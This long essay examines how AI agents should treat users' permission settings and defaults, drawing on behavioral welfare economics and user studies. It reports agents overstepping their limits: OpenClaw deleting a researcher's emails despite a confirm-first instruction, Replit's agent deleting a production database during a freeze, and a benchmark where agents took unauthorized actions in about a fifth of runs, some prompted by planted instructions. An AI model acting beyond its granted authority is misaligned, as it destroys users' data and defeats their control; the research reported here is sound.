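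This counter-reply succeeds against permissive defaults but largely fails against restrictive ones. An agent has no authority to send a user's email until someone gives it that authority. If "ask before sending" was preselected and the user never changed it, the agent must ask because nobody has authorized it to send without asking, whether or not the setting reflects the user's preference. If "send without asking" was preselected, the company is treating the user's inaction as authorization, and the agent needs some sign that the user understood and accepted the setting.

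Claude Code's August change of default is a harder case than either, because the programmers it moved to auto mode saw a notice. Someone who read the notice and carried on has arguably agreed to the change, while someone who dismissed it unread has not agreed to much. Both gave the agent a task, and so permitted the routine steps it requires. The default's authority is most doubtful for steps the programmer would not have expected, which are the ones the classifier is supposed to stop.

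Users can also grant authority by mistake, for instance by misreading a switch labeled "Don't ask before sending". The agent can't detect the mistake, so it isn't at fault for sending the first message. The company that wrote the label had a chance to prevent the error.

Restrictive defaults also lead to uninformed consent. When an agent asks about everything, some users learn to approve requests without reading them, so a company can't avoid the problem just by making its agents ask more often.

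A permission can stay in force after the user stops wanting it, so users need a working way to withdraw it. The law lets a principal revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if the two agreed otherwise, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. Software doesn't always make this easy. Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found few that let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, though most of the commercial agents they examined did. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if a user withdraws consent after one agent has passed work to another, the second agent may carry on anyway, and other services may already have stored the data.

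### When agents ignore an instruction

A setting can be an accurate report and a valid permission and still fail to control the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from a real inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Yue's account of being unable to stop it from a phone and having to run to the computer. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue said that on the full inbox the agent lost the instruction during compaction, when software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working.

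Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete them. Either way, Yue's preference was clear and had not changed, and asking her about it in a better way would not have saved the messages. Her instruction existed only as text in the agent's conversation, and nothing in the surrounding software enforced it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a declared freeze on changes.

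*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of how often agents stay within their instructions when nothing else restrains them. In one example, a user called Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Although Emily loses nothing she wanted, and the agent may have predicted her wishes perfectly, it has made a decision that she had kept for herself.

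The researchers turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task came with a list of actions that the user had not authorized but that were technically possible in the test environment. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

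Agents exceeded their authority about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary pressures in the task led agents to exceed their authority more often than malicious instructions planted in what they read (23.5% against 17.6%). These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and put some pressure on the agent in each one. But an agent can finish a task while exceeding its authority, as happened in 19.1% of completed runs.

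Agents that consulted the user before finishing went beyond their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only an association, since an agent careful enough to ask may be more careful in general. The user in the benchmark was also another AI model, instructed to refuse any unauthorized action the agent proposed, which human users do much less reliably.

### What people did with rules of their own

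Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether people use standing rules to settle decisions in advance. In August 2026, 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of preparing for a trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages.

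One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight through and passing ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Nothing was preselected, so default effects can't explain the answers.

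| Who decided | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, on every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| AI reviewer, then user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User's own rules, then user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules were the least protected. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

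The main reason is that the rules settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four of their rules. Of the 245 overreaching actions, 199 went back to the user, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 went through automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" was a sensible choice for money, messages and deletions, where a blanket rule would have either blocked useful actions or allowed unwanted ones. For private information, the choice is harder to explain, because every attempt to read private data that day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 agreed when the assistant asked to read their private messages. They could not have known in advance that no useful request would come. "Ask" was also the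 middle of three options, and the compromise effect may have made it more attractive.

Participants held back from committing even when their views seemed clear. Before the task, everyone answered two example questions for each kind of action. In 22 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" to both or "do it automatically" to both, but then chose the matching rule in only 11. In nearly all the others, they chose "ask".

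Their earlier answers also predicted poorly what they did minutes later. They approved 24 of the 56 actions that came to them through an "ask" rule and that they had said the assistant should never do on its own. The earlier answers look unstable as reports, although some people may have found the actual request more reasonable than the example. None of the approvals broke a rule, because "ask" left the decision to them.

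It isn't clear why people approved more when the prompt came from their own rule. The two groups faced slightly different prompts, since a "never" rule removed some actions before the user saw them, but this can't account for the gap. Even if people would have refused all 46 actions that their rules settled automatically, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still well above 40.3%. Approval fatigue doesn't fit well either, because the people with the most prompts refused the most overreach. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel that they have dealt with the risk and relax, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

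Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first but later added participants only to the rule-writing group, which had ended up smaller. Among the 94 people from the first round, 16 of them rule-writers, the pattern was if anything stronger, with rule-writers blocking 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved everything. A more serious limit is that the day was a simulation lasting about ten minutes, with nobody's money or messages at stake. People may also have chosen "ask" because they had only four broad categories and couldn't write narrower rules.

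The results don't establish that the rule-writers were worse off. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, and a participant might have been glad to have the lounge pass. Approving the purchase at runtime also authorizes it, even though it goes beyond the original request. But the rules didn't provide a limit that held without a further decision. The rule-writers didn't seem to notice this, since they felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

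### A "never" rule and a direct request

Suppose a user sets the rule "never spend money" and two weeks later tells the agent to book a $35 ride to the airport. If the rule is only a report of what the user wants, the request is better evidence because it is newer and about this specific purchase, so the agent should book the ride. If the rule is a permission, the user can change it, and the request looks like a change. But the user may have forgotten the rule, and an agent that drops it without telling them would be treating approval for one ride as approval to spend in general.

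The agent would do better to mention the rule and ask whether to make an exception for this ride. That takes a few seconds and leaves the rule in place for everything else. The request has to be explicit, however. "Get me to the airport by six" could mean finding the right bus, so it shouldn't count as permission to spend money. The request also has to come from the user, because an email the agent has read could contain the same words, and a "never" rule doesn't protect against fraud if a forged message can lift it.

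Yan's assistant handled such cases without asking. The "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's goals required, and the assistant reported that it had skipped them. That would have satisfied a user who meant the rules as a strict limit, but one who meant them as a general preference would have missed the ride.

### An "ask" rule and months of yeses

Suppose a user keeps "ask before sending email" for six months and approves every message within a second. The setting is now a doubtful report of what the user prefers, because they have either come to trust the agent or stopped reading. The permission hasn't changed, since each approval covered only one email and not whether the agent should keep asking.

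Even a thousand approvals don't show that the user has given up the instruction to ask before sending a message, because approving requests is what the instruction provided for. It would be different if the agent had sometimes sent a message without asking and the user had noticed and let it pass. Someone who knowingly tolerates a departure from an instruction gives others a reason to think they no longer insist on it.

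The agent may still propose a change. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for one recipient, the agent could offer an "allow" rule for that recipient while still requiring approval for new ones. But a user who approves everything within a second will probably approve that offer just as quickly. If the offer looks like any other prompt, the agent will have gained a standing permission because the user wasn't paying attention.

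### Rules against one's later self

Some people make rules because they distrust what they will want later. A user who has sent angry messages at night might tell an agent to hold any email to a client written after 11 p.m. until the next morning. At midnight the user writes a furious reply and orders the agent to send it at once. On the report view, the order is the latest evidence of what the user wants, and on the permission view, the user is free to change the rule. The agent has a reason to wait only if the rule is a commitment, and obeying the midnight order would defeat the rule's purpose.

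The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Jon Elster both studied this kind of precommitment. Elster's main example was Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them, and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that binding oneself requires an act that sets up something in the outside world to make the later choice harder, so leaving things as they are doesn't count. By that standard, people can't bind their later selves with a default setting they never touched.

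Schelling described a Denver clinic where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction, addressed to someone they dreaded telling, such as a licensing board. They left the letter with the clinic and agreed to random tests, and the clinic mailed it if they failed one. Schelling also observed that the law offers almost no way to make an enforceable promise to oneself, since the person who is owed a promise can always waive it. Ordinary agency law has the same gap, because a representative who must follow every lawful instruction has to obey even when the person tells them to abandon an earlier commitment.

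An agent could fill the gap without taking away the user's power to stop it. The right to revoke authority lets the user make an agent do less at any moment, but it doesn't require every request to do more to take effect immediately. Under British rules for online gambling, a customer who lowers a deposit limit gets the lower limit straight away, while one who raises it has to wait at least 24 hours. An email agent could likewise accept new restrictions at once and delay removing those the user had marked as binding.

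The user has to mark a setting as a commitment, because "never" looks the same on a settings page whether it expresses ordinary caution or self-restraint. A person who clicked it in a hurry should not be locked out of their own mailbox. If the wording of a screen can sway people's choices, it can also sway them into binding themselves, so these rules need clearer evidence that the user understood them than any other setting does.

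The length of the delay matters as well. Ulysses could be sure that no good reason to untie him would come up while the ship was within earshot of the Sirens, but the email user might have a client whose website goes down at midnight. Holding an angry reply until eight in the morning will rarely do much harm, but a rule that kept the user from answering an urgent message for a week could lose them the client.

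## Which choice counts when a user's choices conflict

A binding setting limits what an agent may do, but a company still has to decide which setting to preselect and when its agent should suggest a change. Both decisions depend on what is good for the user, which is hard to determine when the same person would pick "ask before sending email" on one screen and "send automatically" on another.

Economists usually take people's choices as the measure of what is good for them. In behavioral welfare economics, they look for a workable measure when choices change with how the options are presented. They developed the field mostly with governments in mind, but a company that designs a settings screen is in much the same position.

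### Counting only what people choose everywhere

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use a person's choices to judge what is better for that person, but only where the choices don't conflict. They separate the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the default, the labels or the time. They count one option as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

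Suppose a user can choose between "ask", "automatic", and "automatic, with no record of what was sent". The user picks "ask" on some screens and "automatic" on others, but never picks the third setting when either of those is available. Both are then better for the user than the third setting. Neither is better than the other, so a company could not claim to help this user by switching them from "ask" to "automatic" or back.

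Bernheim and Rangel suggest telling an option from a condition by checking what changes when somebody else makes the decision. If a planner chooses whether someone gets a red car or a green one, the color means the same thing as it would if that person chose, so it is part of the option. By this test, a box that was already ticked is only a condition, but the recipient of an email is part of the option. So are the interruptions that come with "ask", because the user lives with them whoever picked the setting.

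The main attraction of this criterion is that it never overrules a choice. Anything a person picks under admissible conditions counts as one of the best options on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property settles more comparisons. They also prove that a series of improvements can never return to its starting point, so a planner who follows the rule can't become a money pump. The criterion doesn't require a theory of what goes on in the person's mind.

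This approach leaves many cases undecided, including most of the disputed ones. If the first figure on a screen can move a user's spending limit anywhere between $50 and $200, every limit in that range counts as best. One odd screen can also overturn a conclusion that ninety-nine others support.

Bernheim and Rangel would reduce the ambiguity by setting aside choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the street, although they know traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices under sound conditions. The forty approvals are suspect because the user didn't open the drafts, but they aren't necessarily mistakes, since the user might have sent all forty after reading them.

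Even if we set the approvals aside, the choices on the two screens still conflict, and the user may have understood both options well. The rule also doesn't settle whether to trust what people choose in advance or what they choose in the moment. Some would favor the setting because the user picked it away from the pressure of the inbox. Others would favor a decision made at the prompt, where the user can feel how disruptive an interruption is. Bernheim and Rangel think that patterns of choice alone can't resolve this disagreement.

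### Learning from people who resist the default

Data from many users can reveal more than a single user's conflicting choices can. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) starts with the people whose choice does not depend on the frame (here, the default).

Suppose a company randomly assigns its new users a starting setting. Of those who start on "ask", 80% end up on "ask". Of those who start on "automatic", 40% do. If nobody would choose against the default both times, there are only three kinds of user:

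| What the user would do | Share of users |
|---|---|
| End on "ask" under either default | 40% |
| End on "automatic" under either default | 20% |
| Keep whichever default they get | 40% |

The first figure comes from the people who switched to "ask" when "automatic" was the default, and the second from those who switched away from "ask". Among the 60% who choose consistently, 40/60, or two thirds, want "ask". If *q* is the share of default-followers who want "ask", then the share of all users who want it is

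0.40 + 0.40*q*,

which lies anywhere from 40% (*q* = 0) to 80% (*q* = 1).

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- What people want doesn't itself depend on the default. This fails if users sensibly take the default as expert advice and change their minds because of it.
- The two groups are alike. Random assignment takes care of this, but a comparison of users before and after a change of default might not.
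- People who choose the same setting under both defaults really want it. This fails if something else misleads them both times, such as a label that hides a drawback.
- Nobody chooses against the default both times.

These estimates depend heavily on the last assumption. It would fail if some users distrusted the company and picked the opposite of whatever it preselects. If a share *d* of users did this, the consistent groups would shrink to 40% − *d* and 20% − *d*, so *d* could be as high as 20%. At that extreme, only 20% of users would consistently choose "ask" and nobody would consistently choose "automatic". We could not infer what the other 80% want from their choices. The possible share of all users who want "ask" therefore widens to between 20% and 100%, and two thirds becomes the lowest possible share among consistent users.

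The method works even when each person makes only one choice under one default, but people who resist a default may want different things from people who follow it. Goldin and Reck found signs of this in Madrian and Shea's data on automatic enrollment in a retirement plan. About 63% of employees were unaffected by the default, and 78% of those wanted to enroll. But the types of employees who were more often unaffected were also more likely to want to enroll, which suggests that those who followed the default were less likely to want to.

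The size of the difference depends on the model. When Goldin and Reck assumed that followers wanted the same thing as consistent employees of similar age, sex, race and pay, they estimated that 71% of followers wanted to enroll. When they assumed that people resist a default only if enough is at stake for them, the estimate fell to 56%.

A company could learn more by making it easier for a random half of its users to switch away from the default. Suppose that with a one-click switch, 65% end on "ask" when it is the default and 45% when it isn't. Then 45% consistently choose "ask", 35% consistently choose "automatic", and 20% follow the default. The easier switch has led a fifth of all users, who would otherwise have followed the default, to choose consistently: 5% of all users choose "ask" and 15% choose "automatic". Only a quarter of this group wants "ask", compared with two thirds of the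 people who resisted the default when switching was harder. The possible share of all users who want "ask" narrows to between 45% and 65%.

An agent can't use any of this to work out what one default-follower wants. In the original example, half the users who started on "ask" and stayed there would have chosen it anyway, and the other half would have kept "automatic" if they had started on that, but their records look the same. Even if the agent could identify a follower, it still wouldn't know what that person wants, because the four assumptions put no limit on what followers want. A better estimate of *q* would help a company choose a default for everyone, but it would still describe only a group.

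What the email user's setting shows depends on which option was preselected. If they chose "ask" when "automatic" was preselected, they want it, provided the assumptions hold. If "ask" was preselected, the figures here suggest they are about as likely to have merely kept it as to want it. Some theorists would say that someone who follows the default has no preference worth counting, and they would end the analysis at the two-thirds figure.

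### The self without errors

Many behavioral economists want to go further and work out what a person would have chosen without errors. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein compare people's actual decisions with the ones they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to reconstruct such preferences "preference purification".

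Purification is a natural idea because some errors are obvious. Households often pay more than they need to for the same electricity because tariffs are confusing, and hardly anyone would say they prefer the higher bill. A user who misreads "Don't ask before sending" makes a similar error. Purification could also settle cases that Bernheim and Rangel leave open, if an error-free user would clearly pick one setting.

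In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that people have a rational inner self to consult. They argue that preference purification assumes an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how that agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

Their argument uses the example of Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, memory, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment, and if they don't, he will still feel Joe's inclination toward the more prominent item. He breaks no rule of reasoning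 by acting on it, so his choice can also depend on the display.

If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit for Joe, perhaps arbitrarily. It would be odd to say that Joe had wanted that ranking all along.

The email user could have the same problem. A perfectly attentive user would catch a message addressed to the wrong client, but might still not know how many interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one embarrassment. If the user's answer depends on whether the screen mentions the interruptions or the embarrassment first, removing the user's errors might not make that answer any firmer. Methods that train AI models on human ratings make a similar assumption. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that these methods treat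 people's ratings as noisy reflections of a true reward function.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reached them. That avoids the doubtful psychology, but it may not be enough to pick a setting, since a user could hold one coherent set of attitudes that favored "ask" and another that favored "automatic". *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that purified preferences conflict with the evidence that people construct their preferences, and defends a different standard for judging that someone has chosen badly.

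Even correcting errors of fact can be contentious, though Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* describes an easy case. Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have taken the red box of apples. Sugden does not dispute that the red box is better for her.

In an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues, people often valued the same investment differently depending on whether they read its final payout or its rate of return. For people who misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated the answer based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that the inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong. He compares the two descriptions to two languages, and says someone who can't translate between them will give inconsistent answers.

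A settings screen could raise the same difficulty. For a user who sends 1,000 emails a month, an agent that gets 99.9% of messages right makes about one mistake a month. Some users would probably choose "automatic" after reading the percentage but "ask" after reading the monthly figure. Explaining that the two figures are equivalent would help, but a user who understood this might still not know which reaction to trust.

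### Asking people to judge for themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This works well in many cases. In *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes cases by what people wanted beforehand. Some people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it, like a user who wants "ask" but can't find the setting. Others have a self-control problem that a nudge could help them overcome. The standard is difficult to apply when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself produces the preference.

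*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of a difficult case, in which a woman called Mary prefers her default health plan, a cheap one with limited coverage. In a parallel world where the default is a more expensive and comprehensive plan, she prefers that one, so both defaults pass the test.

Sugden (2017) replied that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard, and that sticking to either would make *Nudge* less persuasive. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), the underlying problem is that preferences that depend on the context can't be used to choose the context. For example, an email user who has spent six months on "ask" might be glad of it, but might have been just as glad of "automatic". Sunstein suggests that such cases could be settled by studying people's welfare directly,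 or by looking at what informed people choose when they are required to choose. Either would give a company some guidance, but the individual user would no longer be the judge.

Sugden accepts a narrower version of the test, in which a correction is legitimate if people admit to the error. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably welcome a regulator who makes insurers display the most important clauses prominently. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules for cars by arguing that buyers neglect running costs. Sugden replies that this argument fails unless the buyers agree that they do.

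By this standard, a user who admits they stopped reading the prompts could accept an agent that makes the riskiest messages stand out. A user who believes they read every draft would have no such reason to accept it, even if the log showed that they hadn't opened any.

### Protecting opportunity instead

If people lack consistent preferences, one response is to stop trying to satisfy those preferences. In *The community of advantage*, Sugden (2019) proposes that each person has reason to want more opportunity, including the opportunity to change their mind. A 30-year-old choosing a pension can see that a larger one is better without knowing whether they will later spend it on a cruise, care or a home for stray dogs. They don't need consistent preferences, now or later, to see this.

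Sugden writes about markets, but the idea carries over fairly easily to agents. A company should offer both "ask" and "automatic", make it easy to switch, and not treat users who go back and forth as needing correction. An agent that sends an email without asking takes away the user's chance to stop it, which is a reason to keep asking until the user gives up that chance. However, answering prompts takes time that the user could spend on other things.

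The proposal is much less helpful for choosing defaults. Both starting screens offer the same two settings, so if switching is equally easy from each, the user has the same opportunities either way. The proposal also works poorly for people who want fewer options, such as the user who asks the agent to hold angry emails until morning. Sugden concedes that he wrote relatively little in his book about people who want to constrain themselves, and that he may have been too casual in doubting that there are many.

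Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, see the criterion as a step in the right direction but argue that it doesn't fully account for what people need. A sense of control may matter as well as the number of options. In Iyer and colleagues' survey, people who felt more able to shape what an AI produced also felt more in control of the experience and reported larger gains in what they could do. This is only a correlation, but a setting that users never find is unlikely to make them feel in control.

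### Wishing one read more

The email user might keep approving drafts unread and sincerely wish they didn't. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting to do something and wanting to have, or to be moved by, a particular desire. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt thought people have the will they want when they are moved by the desires they want to be moved by.

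On this view, the user's approvals come from a desire to get rid of the prompt, but the user would rather be moved by the desire to know what is going out in their name. A search for errors can miss this conflict, because the user understands the settings and knows that they aren't reading. An agent that took the approvals as a reason to stop asking would be acting on a desire the user doesn't stand behind.

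But "I wish I read more" can mean several things. Frankfurt described a therapist who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand patients, without wanting to take the drug. Similarly, a user might like the idea of being careful without wanting to spend half an hour a day reading drafts. Or they may only want somebody to catch the mistakes, in which case a good automated reviewer would be enough. The agent would need to find out which the user meant before it changed anything.

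The standard objection, which Gary Watson raised in 1975, is that a want about another want is still a want, so it is unclear why it should have more authority. If its authority depends on a third want, there is no obvious place to stop. Bernheim and Rangel meet the same regress when they consider letting people choose which of their own choices should count. That would be another choice, made under its own conditions, and giving it a higher status would be arbitrary. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that questions about further levels no longer arise. Some users may be that committed to a preference about reading their email, but probably not many.

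Sugden rejects the idea that autonomy requires this kind of endorsement. He sees autonomy as a person's sense of being in control of their actions, which someone can have even if their choices vary with the context. He also thinks that momentary cues can influence people's views about what matters in life as much as they influence choices. The wish to read more might be strongest just after a mistake, or when a researcher asks about it, and fade by the next morning. A wish that the user repeats on ordinary days, and acts on when it is easy, would be much better evidence.

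### Where the answers agree

Forty approvals given without reading don't give an agent good grounds to stop asking for approval under any of these approaches. They aren't informed choices between "ask" and "automatic", and they don't show what an attentive user would choose or what this user would endorse. An advocate of purification might still conclude that the user would be better off with "automatic", but would need other evidence, such as what the user decides after reading a sample of drafts.

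There is also broad agreement about plain mistakes. If the user misread a switch, Bernheim and Rangel would set the choice aside, Sunstein would help the user get the setting they wanted, and Sugden would not object as long as the user recognized the mistake when someone pointed it out. All of them would accept the choice of a user who understands both settings, picks "ask" whichever one is preselected, and is still glad of it months later.

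If a user would have kept either default and been content with it, Bernheim and Rangel would call both settings acceptable, Sugden would mainly want the user to be able to switch, and someone trying to work out what the user would choose if they made no errors might search for a preference that isn't there. A company that has to pick a default for this user will need another reason, such as that an unnecessary prompt wastes a few seconds while a bad email can't be taken back. That is a sensible reason to start with "ask", but it is based on the consequences of the two errors rather than the user's choices.

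## Eliciting settings and combining them with observed behavior

A company's choice of default matters less if the company gets better answers from users. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) proposed a "building code" for getting such answers. If people construct many of their preferences when asked, whoever asks the question can help them do so well or badly.

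People can form a poor preference if they don't first think about what matters to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote Payne and colleagues' observation that people may try to solve the wrong problem, using objectives they would not find most important on reflection. Someone who overlooks an objective may also ignore the information relevant to it. For example, a user who is thinking only about interruptions may skip the information about mistakes on a setup screen. The screen could therefore ask what the user hopes to save time on, and what they would hate the agent to get wrong, before it shows any options.

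Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, made a similar argument about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect nature. They thought the surveys made respondents think about too much at once, and proposed breaking the question into parts. The question "How autonomous should your agent be?" has the same problem, because the user has to weigh time, mistakes and privacy across every task.

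Payne and colleagues add that the code should depend on the purpose. A company that wants to predict which mode people will pick should test them in ordinary conditions, when they are hurried and distracted, but one that wants to design an agent around what people want should give them more help than they would ordinarily have.

### Better questions and their costs

An active-choice design has no default, so the person must pick an option to continue. In the organ-donation experiments, people without a default agreed to donate more often than people who had to opt in. Numeric settings, such as a spending limit, should also start blank, because a figure people see first can shift their answer. *Making Better Decisions* (Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, 2005) describes a study in which people who had seen no other figure would pay $10 for a headache remedy. Those who had first seen $1.90 would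 pay $3.20 on average, and those who had first seen $19 would pay $17.80.

But active choice also makes people with no view give an answer, and the wording and the other options can still influence what they choose. In Yan's experiment, people chose "ask" for most of their rules even though nothing was preselected. A "decide later" button would let undecided users say so, though the agent would still need to do something in the meantime. Johnson and colleagues point out that every choice has an outcome for people who do nothing, and recommend a default when strong evidence favors one option for most people. A company with such evidence gives up the benefit of a good default if it stays neutral.

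A slider from "cautious" to "independent" leaves users to guess what each position means. Designers could instead present concrete cases, for example by showing a blunt reply to an angry client and asking whether the agent should send it. The cases should be hard, because practice on easy choices made the students Hoeffler and Ariely studied more confident but no more consistent.

Cases can also show how small risks add up. Johnson and colleagues note that a 1% yearly chance of death becomes more than 25% over 30 years. An agent that misdirects one email in 10,000 and sends 20 every working day has about a 39% chance of misdirecting at least one within a year. For retirement savings, Johnson and colleagues built a tool with 100 markers, each standing for a 1% chance. Savers drag the markers to the incomes they would like, a meter shows the arrangement's total cost, and the program draws outcomes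 at random to show what might happen. An agent's setup screen could take 100 of the user's past emails and show which ones the agent would have sent without asking under each setting.

We don't know whether such displays lead to better settings. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know much more about what changes people's choices than about what makes those choices more satisfying. Cases take time to read, and whoever selects them can influence people's answers. Those answers can also be poor predictors of what people later approve. Yan's participants approved actions that, minutes earlier, they had said the assistant should never take on its own.

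Asking a question in two opposed wordings can expose the effect of wording, though it does not remove it. One question on a screen might be whether the agent may "send outside the company without showing you", and another, several questions later, whether it must "show you before sending outside the company". Neither version uses the word "not", which users can easily overlook. A user who says yes to both, or no to both, has not yet given the agent a usable answer.

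In medicine, asking people about the same preference in a second way has revealed a great deal of disagreement between their answers. In one study that Johnson and colleagues review, 63 men valued states of health in two ways. They rated each state on a scale from death to perfect health, and they said how many years of life they would give up to be well instead. Only two men ranked the states in the same order both times. When researchers put the two sets of answers into the same model of prostate cancer, the recommended treatment differed for 21% to 52% of the men, depending on the assumed severity of the cancer.

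A company could show users their contradictory answers side by side and let them resolve the conflict, but there is little evidence on how well this works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a more deliberative procedure, tested on two managers of oyster habitat. Their answers seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give extra weight to the most important feature when choosing between options. But two people are a very small sample, and most users would not sit through a long procedure to set up an email agent. Repeating questions also annoys people, and some will remember their first answer. A company could instead give each of two wordings to a random half of its users, which would measure the overall effect of wording but not identify which users are unsure.

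If controls are organized by consequence, a user can set one rule for spending money and another for contacting people, whichever tools the agent uses. Some programmers already treat actions differently according to their consequences. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at Garner Health who uses auto mode in every session but configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so they show what some satisfied customers do and may not be typical.

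The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that people who wrote rules by consequence blocked less overreach than people who approved every action. They saw fewer prompts but had to spend time writing the rules. In total they spent 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 for the other group, a difference too uncertain to show that the rules saved time. The rules would probably save more time over months of use, since people write them only once.

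Software has to work out which consequences each tool can have, and it makes mistakes. Yan tested a language model on 120 tools that people had labeled. Under a "never" rule, the model would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%.

Finally, users can review a setting after using it for a while. In Hoeffler and Ariely's first experiment, the students who had heard sample noises beforehand contradicted their final ratings in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. They heard each noise they chose, so they could learn from the results, although drift in their preferences could also explain the decline.

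A user can gain some of this experience without taking the risk. LookOut, a Microsoft research program from the 1990s, read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains that users who kept it in manual mode could have it display a red check mark whenever it would have acted. Pointing at the icon showed what it would have done. An email agent set to "ask" could likewise mark the drafts it would have sent without asking. After a few weeks, the user could review a sample and choose a setting again, on a screen with nothing preselected. The main drawback is that a user who clicks through prompts may also click through the review.

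### When asking is worth the interruption

Even a carefully chosen setting leaves cases that it doesn't cover, and there the agent has to decide whether to ask. LookOut estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. It then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. Suppose the outcomes have these values on a scale from 0 to 1:

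| LookOut's response | User wants a meeting scheduled | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

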